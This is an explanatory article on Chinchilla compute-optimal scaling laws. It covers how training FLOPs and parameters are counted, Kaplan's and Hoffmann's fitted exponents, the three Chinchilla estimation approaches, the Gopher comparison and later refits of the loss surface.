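# Chinchilla scaling and how training FLOPs are counted: embeddings, output heads and self-attention

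## What question do compute-optimal scaling laws answer?

Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a language model, an AI system that predicts how a text continues, and the amount of text that trains it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 such models at the AI company DeepMind and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They built the Chinchilla model to test this. Their rule is one of several scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict a large one. The numbers in such a law depend on how researchers count a model's size and the computation used to train it, and they have counted both in different ways.

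### Tokens, loss and training compute

A language model processes tokens rather than words. A tokenizer keeps common words whole and cuts rarer ones into pieces. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), "Leiden" becomes two tokens, "Lei" and "den", while "beautiful" and "summer" remain single tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted 1.4 tokens per word in their training text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study that preceded Chinchilla. Their vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, had 50,257 entries.

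At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty in the right token gives zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text. Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in a vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. Real text cannot be predicted perfectly, so the loss has a floor, usually written E, that no increase in model size or data can remove. The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss.

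N is the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. In the forward pass of each training step, the model computes predictions for a batch of text. In the backward pass, the training program works out how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens. That total includes 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text and less than half a pass through its filtered web crawl.

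Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOPs in all those forward and backward passes, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. A simple approximation, the 6ND rule, puts it at six FLOPs per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this comes to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. A machine performing 10^15 FLOPs per second would need ten years to do this computation.

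### The parts of a transformer and their sizes

The models are transformers, and four numbers determine most of their arithmetic: the width d, the number of layers L, the vocabulary size V and the context length S, which is the number of tokens the model processes together.

The model looks up each token's row in the embedding table, a matrix with V rows and d columns. That row, a vector of d numbers, then passes through L blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

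Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Three d-by-d matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies a token's query with the key of each token up to that point, converts the resulting scores into fractions that add up to one, and uses the fractions to form a weighted sum of the values. A fourth d-by-d matrix processes the result, so attention has 4d² weights per block. The key-query products and the weighted sums use no learned weights, but they require FLOPs, and more of them the longer the context. The 6ND rule leaves these FLOPs out.

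The feed-forward part processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector from d numbers to 4d, a simple non-linear function is applied to each number, and a second matrix shrinks the vector back to d. These two matrices have 8d² weights, which brings the total for the block to 12d². After the last block, the output head, a d-by-V matrix, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Some designs reuse the embedding table as the output head, in which case its weights count once.

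GPT-3's proportions shift across its eight sizes. The largest has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and the smallest has 12 layers and a width of 768.

| Part | Weights | GPT-3, largest | GPT-3, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | Vd | 0.6 billion | 38.6 million |
| Attention, all blocks | 4Ld² | 58.0 billion | 28.3 million |
| Feed-forward, all blocks | 8Ld² | 116.0 billion | 56.6 million |
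| Output head | Vd if separate | shared with embedding table | shared with embedding table |
| Sum | 12Ld² + Vd | 174.6 billion | 123.5 million |

The sums are close to the published sizes of 175 billion and 125 million parameters. Most of the shortfall for the smaller model comes from omitting the vectors that mark each token's position. The embedding table holds 0.4 percent of the parameters in the largest model and 31 percent in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues left it out by measuring size in non-embedding parameters. This barely changes the count for the largest models but greatly reduces it for the smallest, which matters because scaling laws are fitted to small models.

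The factor 12 is specific to this design. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, written at Google DeepMind, describes a now common feed-forward part with three matrices instead of two. With the same expansion to 4d, the blocks have 16Ld² weights in total, and a separate embedding table and output head add 2Vd.

### Power laws and their exponents

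In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whose size depends on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found that, given ample data, the loss is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies it by 0.84, so a loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.5, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.1. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss under this law takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

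A straight line of this kind cannot continue forever. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) restrict the power law for the reducible loss to a middle range, between a plateau where the model has too little data to learn from and the floor E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law without a floor and saw no bend in the range they measured, though they expected one eventually.

Power laws appear a second time in this subject, with compute as the input and the best model size or the best amount of data as the output:

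N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b

Here "opt" marks the compute-optimal values, the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. If a is 0.5, the optimal model size grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold. Under the 6ND rule, a and b must add up to one because N times D is proportional to C.

### The allocation problem

Hoffmann and colleagues state the problem formally. For a given compute budget C, find the N and D that

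minimise loss(N, D) subject to FLOPs(N, D) = C.

GPT-3's compute budget of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs could also have trained a model of 17.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or one of 1.75 trillion parameters on 30 billion tokens. The first model would be too small to make full use of the text, and the second would run out of compute early in its training. The lowest loss lies somewhere between these extremes. Because the product of parameters N and tokens D is fixed, one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. At the best split, the loss saved by the extra parameters equals the loss added by the missing tokens.

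The trade-off between larger models and longer training is "exactly why people turn to scaling laws" (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). Researchers still formulate the problem the same way, although the early answers have been superseded. For example, *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula for the loss but still minimises it under the constraint C = 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can typically afford to train a large model only once, on a budget they often know in advance from the number of processors and the time available. When a bug in a filter left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, for example, Brown and colleagues kept the model as it was because retraining cost too much. They could hardly have afforded to train it at several sizes to see which was best. Developers therefore choose N and D by extrapolating from smaller runs, and an error in the exponents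 has a larger effect the further they extrapolate.

### Kaplan's answer and the models that followed it

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the first influential answer in January 2020. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text, and they modelled the loss as the sum of two terms. The first falls by about 16 percent for every tenfold increase in model size, and the second falls by a factor of almost six for every tenfold increase in training steps. For a fixed compute budget, the sum is lowest when the training-length term is about a tenth of the size term. A modest number of steps is enough to reach that point, so additional compute lowers the loss most when it goes mainly to more parameters.

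The formula predicted a = 0.71. The training runs themselves gave

N_opt ∝ C^0.73 and D_opt ∝ C^0.27.

Ten times the compute thus meant a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much data (Hoffmann and colleagues give rounded figures of 5.5 and 1.8). A thousand times the compute meant a model 155 times larger, trained on 6.5 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded, "Big models may be more important than big data."

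They also estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size could reach the same loss with only 20 percent more compute, which suggests that small mistakes in size matter little. However, they reported a problem with their extrapolation. To keep a model from overfitting, that is, from fitting its training text at the expense of new text, the data would have to grow as C^0.54, twice the exponent of the efficient allocation. They estimated that these two trends would conflict at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must fail at or before that point.

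GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with more than a hundred times the parameters of the largest model in the scaling study. Brown and colleagues, who included Kaplan and McCandlish, cite that study as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare their 2.7-billion-parameter version with RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters. Both took roughly the same compute because the larger model trained on correspondingly fewer tokens. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens each, which is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 1.7 for the largest.

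Training on about 300 billion tokens became common. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest dense models of early 2022, in which every parameter helps process every token. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their numbers.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
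| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

The LaMDA entry is uncertain. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives the model 674 billion training tokens, four times the entry's figure, but that is still fewer than five tokens per parameter.

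Developers had increased model size even faster than Kaplan's exponents imply. By the 6ND rule, training Megatron-Turing NLG took 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for model size, that much compute would have gone to a model about twice as large as GPT-3, trained on 30 percent more text. Microsoft and Nvidia instead built a model three times as large and trained it on 10 percent less text.

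## What did the Chinchilla experiments find?

Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, as their test case. Training it had taken 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, and they wanted to know which model would have reached the lowest loss with the same compute. They estimated this in three ways from much smaller training runs. All three estimates gave a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters, trained on several times as much text as Gopher's 300 billion tokens. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every task they measured.

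### The training runs

The estimates come from over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, each trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The training text came from MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles that DeepMind had also used for Gopher. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million.

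The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, usually falls during a run. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve that lasted as long as the run. In a separate experiment, they stretched the curve to as much as five times the run's length. The final loss was clearly worse when the curve was more than 25 percent longer than the run, because training stopped while the learning rate was still high. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, so using midway losses in place of short runs makes training on less data look worse than it is. Kaplan and colleagues had used a single schedule for all their models.

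The losses were also repeatable, so one run per configuration was enough to compare model sizes. Five models of 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on a different random subset of the text, reached an average loss of 2.488 with a standard deviation of 0.003.

### Approach 1: the lower envelope of the training curves

Hoffmann and colleagues trained four models at each of a series of sizes, from 70 million to just over 10 billion parameters. At each size, the longest run processed sixteen times as many tokens as the shortest. They smoothed each training curve and interpolated between its points to get a loss for every amount of compute reached during the run.

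They then overlaid all the curves. At each of 1,500 compute values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed so far. These points form the lower envelope of the curves. Power laws fitted to them gave exponents of a = 0.50 for model size and b = 0.50 for training tokens. Extrapolating the fits to Gopher's compute budget gave an optimal model of 67 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

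All the points on the envelope fell within the last 15 percent of their runs, so a run was competitive only near its planned end. This agrees with the learning-rate experiment.

### Approach 2: parabolas through nine IsoFLOP curves

For their second estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, at each one. With compute fixed, a model's size determines how many tokens it is trained on. Under the 6ND rule, 10^21 FLOPs is enough to train a model of one billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or a model of ten billion parameters on 17 billion.

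The final losses for one budget, plotted against model size, form an IsoFLOP curve. Each of the nine curves had a clear minimum, with undersized models on one side and undertrained models on the other. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve, with model size on a logarithmic axis, and took its minimum as the best size for that budget. They then fitted a power law to the nine minima, which gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have 63 billion parameters and train on 1.4 trillion tokens.

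This approach yields fewer data points than the envelope, but every point comes from a completed run, and it assumes nothing about the overall shape of the loss. It is perhaps the most widely used of the three methods, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which also finds systematic biases in the parabola fits.

### Approach 3: a fitted surface for the loss

Finally, Hoffmann and colleagues pooled the final losses from both sets of runs and fitted one formula to all of them:

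loss(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. A/N^α is how far the loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters would exceed E. B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training, since a real run takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The formula assumes that these two terms add, so the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model.

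The fit has to find five constants. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed losses and used the Huber measure of error, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. They repeated the search from a grid of starting values and kept the best result:

loss(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Theoretical results for simple two-layer networks and standard results on how fast training converges suggest exponents of about one half for both penalties. The fitted exponents are well below that. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21 percent and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by 18 percent, whereas an exponent of one half would give a 29 percent cut in each case.

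This surface implies a = 0.46 and b = 0.54, and a best model of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. The value of a is lower because the fit depends most on the largest runs, where the best model size was already growing more slowly with compute. Runs that used up to 10^21 FLOPs matched the formula less well than larger runs, and the Huber measure in effect treated them as outliers.

| Method | a (model size) | b (training tokens) | Best model for Gopher's budget |
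|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1, lower envelope | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 0.50 (0.501 to 0.512) | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| Approach 2, IsoFLOP parabolas | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 0.51 (0.483 to 0.529) | 63 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Approach 3, fitted surface | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 0.54 (0.542 to 0.543) | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | |

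The token count for Approach 3 comes from the 6ND rule. The ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles of 100 refits, each on a random 80 percent of the data. The range for the surface is only 0.001 wide, far too narrow for a five-constant fit to a few hundred runs. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found problems in the published surface, and their refit agrees with the other two approaches.

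### Deriving the best split from the surface

The surface has one advantage over the other methods: a short calculation gives the best split for any budget. Under the 6ND rule, a budget C and a model size N fix the number of tokens at D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

loss(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

The second term falls as the model grows and the third term rises, because a larger model gets fewer tokens. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N equals zero:

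α × A × N^(−α−1) = β × B × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1)

Multiplying both sides by N and putting D back in gives a simpler condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The left side measures the loss saved by slightly more parameters, and the right side the loss added by correspondingly fewer tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents of the allocation are therefore

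a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The model-size exponent, α, controls how fast the data should grow with compute, and the data exponent, β, controls how fast the model should grow. When β is larger, the data penalty shrinks faster, so fewer extra tokens are needed to keep it in balance with the size penalty, and more of any extra compute can go to parameters. If α and β are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate. The published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give growth exponents of a = 0.45 for model size and b = 0.55 for data. The paper reports 0.46 and 0.54, presumably calculated from unrounded values of α and β.

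Putting N_opt and D_opt back into the loss shows how much additional compute is worth. Both penalties shrink at the same rate, so

loss − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the published constants, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154). Ten times the compute, divided in the best way, multiplies the reducible loss by 0.70, and halving it takes about 91 times the compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits 235 of the Chinchilla data points with both exponents fixed at one third. Then a and b are exactly one half and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the compute. The curve passes almost exactly through the seven compute-optimal points found in the data. Because the exponent was fixed beforehand, this shows that the data are compatible with one sixth but can't rule out a nearby value such as 0.154.

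The formula also makes it possible to see what was wrong with Gopher. These figures follow from the published constants, in nats:

| Split | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
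| Optimum of the formula for 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs: 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 1.931 |

Gopher's data penalty was almost five times its size penalty, so adding parameters could do little to reduce its loss. At the optimum the two penalties are close, at 45 and 55 percent of the reducible loss. The formula puts the optimum at 32 billion parameters here, while the paper reports 40 billion, because the published exponents have only two digits and the extrapolation magnifies the rounding. The difference is not very important because the predicted loss changes little near the optimum. Chinchilla has more than twice as many parameters as the optimum in the last row, yet its predicted loss is only 0.006 higher. For the same reason, the runs cannot locate the optimum precisely.

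### Twenty tokens per parameter

If a and b are both one half, model size and training tokens grow in step and their ratio stays the same at every budget. Hoffmann and colleagues published the compute-optimal number of tokens for a range of model sizes, and dividing one by the other gives the tokens-per-parameter ratio:

| Model size | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 | 20 | 27 |
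| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 280 billion | 21 | 25 | 72 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter describes the first column. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open language model developer EleutherAI, gives it as D = 20P, where P is the number of parameters. The ratio changes with compute as C^(b−a), so even a small difference between a and b matters over a long range. In Approach 3, a difference of 0.08 raises the ratio from 27 at one billion parameters to 94 at one trillion. This increase appears to come from the approach's flawed fit. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the surface using Besiroglu and colleagues' code and found a ratio of about 20 across compute budgets.

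The rule turns the allocation problem into arithmetic. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, C/120 is 4.8 × 10^21, whose square root is 69 billion parameters. Twenty times as many tokens is 1.4 trillion. GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs would have paid for a model of 51 billion parameters and 1.0 trillion tokens, compared with the actual 175 billion and 300 billion. Doubling the model size quadruples the compute, since the tokens double as well.

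The same calculation can be checked on PaLM, which Google released shortly after Chinchilla with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. For that compute, the square root of C/120 gives an optimal size of 144 billion parameters, trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), predicted 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. PaLM still outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks, as Hoffmann and colleagues' methods had predicted, because it used about five times the compute, which outweighed its poor split between parameters and tokens.

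Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, would be the best use of a compute budget much larger than GPT-3's. Their text puts that budget at 4.41 × 10^24 FLOPs, with 4.2 trillion training tokens, and their table puts it at 3.85 × 10^24 FLOPs, with 3.7 trillion. Both budgets are at least twelve times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues considered a trillion-parameter model unlikely to be the best choice below 10^26 FLOPs.

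### Chinchilla against Gopher

The largest IsoFLOP budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, about 190 times smaller than Gopher's, so the estimates for Gopher's budget were a long extrapolation that needed a direct test. For that test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, the upper end of their predicted range, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but half the width, 8,192 instead of 16,384. The number of weights in each block grows with the square of the width, so Chinchilla is about a quarter of Gopher's size.

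Some of the results, in percent correct:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, average over 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions from memory, 64 examples in the prompt | 28.2 | 35.5 |
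| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions, no examples | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, where human experts average 89.8 percent. Chinchilla outscored Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied it in two and scored lower in four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). Its average exceeded the 63.4 percent that a group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, which was still more than a year away. On BIG-bench, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four tasks.

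The scaling laws predict loss, which is only indirectly related to test scores. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the losses were 1.97 and 2.05 nats. The gap of 0.08 is of the same order as the 0.06 that the fitted surface gives for MassiveText. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that more of the test passages may have appeared in Chinchilla's training data, which was over four times as large as Gopher's. They therefore put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests, where they were less concerned about such leakage.

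Several differences besides the split also favoured Chinchilla. DeepMind trained it with AdamW, a newer version of the Adam optimiser used for Gopher, and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recipes on a model of 680 million parameters, and the Chinchilla recipe worked clearly better. They also changed the tokenizer slightly and adjusted the mix of texts. Chinchilla's training used more compute as well, 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs against Gopher's 5.04 × 10^23 by the 6ND rule, although the paper's own formula counts more than that rule and gives somewhat different totals. The extra 17 percent of compute should lower the reducible loss by only about 2 percent, while the fitted surface gives a 19 percent improvement for Chinchilla over Gopher. The effect of the optimiser at full scale is unknown, since DeepMind trained each large model once.

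Some of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher may have come from changes to the training recipe, but the model reached its scores with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. It therefore needs correspondingly less memory and computation for every token it generates.

### A smaller head-to-head and two other datasets

A cleaner test of the split between parameters and tokens used a budget of 10^21 FLOPs. For that budget, Approach 1 predicts an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts 4.68 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 2.80 and 4.74 billion parameters with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. Under the 6ND rule, the smaller model got about 60 billion tokens and the larger one 35 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

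At that budget the two recommended sizes differ by a factor of 1.6. The gap widens with compute because the exponents differ, so experiments on small models could hardly have shown how large it becomes. If the recommended size grows from 4.68 billion parameters with Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, it reaches about 480 billion at Gopher's budget, seven times the 67 billion from Approach 1.

To check that the result did not depend on MassiveText, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP experiment with four budgets each on C4, a public collection of web pages, and on program code from GitHub. C4 gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50, and GitHub gave a = 0.53 and b = 0.47. For Gopher's budget, the best sizes were 73 billion parameters on C4 and 59 billion on code. The losses were very different, since code is much more predictable than web text, but the best way to divide the compute between model size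 and training tokens hardly changed.

### Limits that the authors stated

The only direct evidence at large scale is the comparison between Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues had no runs between their small models and these two because such runs cost too much. The comparison shows that 70 billion parameters were a better choice than 280 billion at this budget, but not whether 40 billion or 100 billion would have been better still. The three approaches give different answers in this range.

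They also assumed a power law, although their own points bend slightly on logarithmic axes. They got different slopes when they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of the points on the lower envelope. At high budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than a single line predicts. If the bend continues, the published exponents overestimate the best model size, and the case against very large models would be stronger than the headline result. Because of the bend, a line fitted only to small models will also have a different exponent from one fitted to data that includes large models.

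The last restriction is that the formula covers only training on new tokens, because no scaling run went through the whole dataset more than once. Chinchilla itself went slightly past this limit. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens included 1.24 passes through the web pages and 3.4 through Wikipedia, but less than one through the books, news and code. A developer who runs out of new text has to repeat much more, and the experiments do not measure how much a repeated token helps.

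### How much compute the new allocation saves

A better split saves compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the savings from the two loss formulas. For a given compute budget, they found the lowest loss that a developer could expect under Kaplan's law, then calculated the smallest budget that would reach the same loss under Chinchilla's. The Kaplan budget was 1.75 times the Chinchilla budget for models on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times for models on the scale of PaLM.

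The saving grows because the two allocations start close together and move apart. The surface fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a similar figure for an actual model, Gopher. With the published constants, a compute-optimal run would match Gopher's predicted loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, about a quarter of the 5.04 × 10^23 that the 6ND rule gives for Gopher.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, repeated the calculation with their own formula and got a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. They expect the factor to stay below ten over much of the compute range developers now use. Both estimates assume that Chinchilla's law is correct and that developers followed Kaplan's allocation before 2022. The second assumption is plausible for GPT-3 and PaLM, since Ho and colleagues point out that their ratios of 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per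 parameter are close to what Kaplan's law recommends. For many other models, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the companies knows which allocation the developers used.

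## How accurate are Chinchilla's estimates?

The three approaches give exponents within 0.04 of each other, but their estimates of how much text a model of a given size needs differ. For 67 billion parameters, Approach 1 gives 1.5 trillion training tokens, Approach 2 gives 1.7 trillion and Approach 3 gives 4.1 trillion. The corresponding training compute ranges from 5.76 × 10^23 to 1.71 × 10^24 FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the low weight that the fit gave to runs that used less compute, but the main cause was that their optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting constants, had stopped too early.

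### Refitting the surface from a published figure

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered data from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. Each point is one training run, with its position showing the compute and model size and its colour showing the loss. They converted the plot to a format that stores coordinates and colours as text, then converted these to numbers. The colour scale has only 256 steps, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and excluded five, which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70 percent higher than those of runs with similar compute.

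They then fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs, with the same Huber loss and the same grid of starting values. The standard errors come from 4,000 refits to resampled data.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
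| a = β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

B is five times larger in the refit, but β is also larger, so the data penalty B/D^β at 100 billion tokens falls from 0.30 to 0.20 nats. The floor E rises by 0.12 nats, which roughly offsets that drop. The two fits therefore predict similar losses within the range of the training runs, but their predictions diverge beyond it.

Two errors made the published fit inaccurate. The first is that the paper rounds β to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 10^11 tokens, this rounding makes the data penalty 13 percent too large. Using 0.2849 closes most of the gap in quality between the two fits.

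The second error was that the optimiser stopped too early. A run whose predicted loss is off by one percent adds only about 10^-5 to the Huber total. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged these numbers over the runs instead of summing them, which made them hundreds of times smaller still, so the optimiser halted before it reached the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of Chinchilla's lead authors, confirmed this after the replication appeared.

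The early stop also explains why the published interval for a is only 0.001 wide. Each refit to resampled data had stopped close to its starting point, so they all gave nearly the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a proper 80 percent interval would be about 0.05 wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval 0.001 wide would require about 600,000 runs.

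With the new constants, Approach 3 agrees with the other two. The best split of Gopher's compute budget becomes 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to the Chinchilla model DeepMind trained. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, compared with 91 times under the published constants.

The refit also reduces the surface's predicted gain for Chinchilla over Gopher from 0.056 to 0.026 nats, further below the 0.08 measured on WikiText-103. This makes it more likely that the new optimiser and the other changes in the training recipe contributed a good part of Chinchilla's improvement.

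Approach 3 is the only one of the three that predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data, so many other researchers had used its constants. Besiroglu and colleagues say the work that may need revising includes studies of inference cost and carbon footprint, as well as several of Epoch AI's own studies.

### The five runs left out

Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of the 245 runs and report that their conclusions survive when they put them back, but the constants change considerably. With all 245 runs, α is 0.345, β is 0.452, and B is 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650. These exponents give a = β/(α+β) = 0.567, although the table that reports them lists 0.512. With these constants, the best split of Gopher's budget is about 120 billion parameters and 0.8 trillion tokens, or 6 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues quote 25.6 tokens per parameter for this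 fit, but the constants give that ratio only at budgets around 10^19 FLOPs.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* supports the higher exponent with a second fit. This fit uses 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10^21 FLOPs, and gives values of *a* between 0.557 and 0.567, depending on the error measure. Its other constants are also close to those of the 245-run fit.

The five runs could reasonably be excluded, because nobody would train a model on less than half a token per parameter, and some of them may have trained badly. But the formula is also weakest for runs like these, because it assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on model size. *Skaling*, by researchers at Meta, tests this assumption on 404 runs from an earlier study, Farseer. Increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. The formula was accurate for balanced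 runs, but its errors reached several percent for large models with little data and small models with a lot of data.

The researchers at Meta add a single exponent, k:

loss(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the Farseer runs, the extra exponent cut the average prediction error from 1.48 to 0.47 percent for models larger than those in the fit. Far outside the fitted range, it cut the error from 5.17 to 0.70 percent on Meta's own 134 runs but only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent on the Farseer runs.

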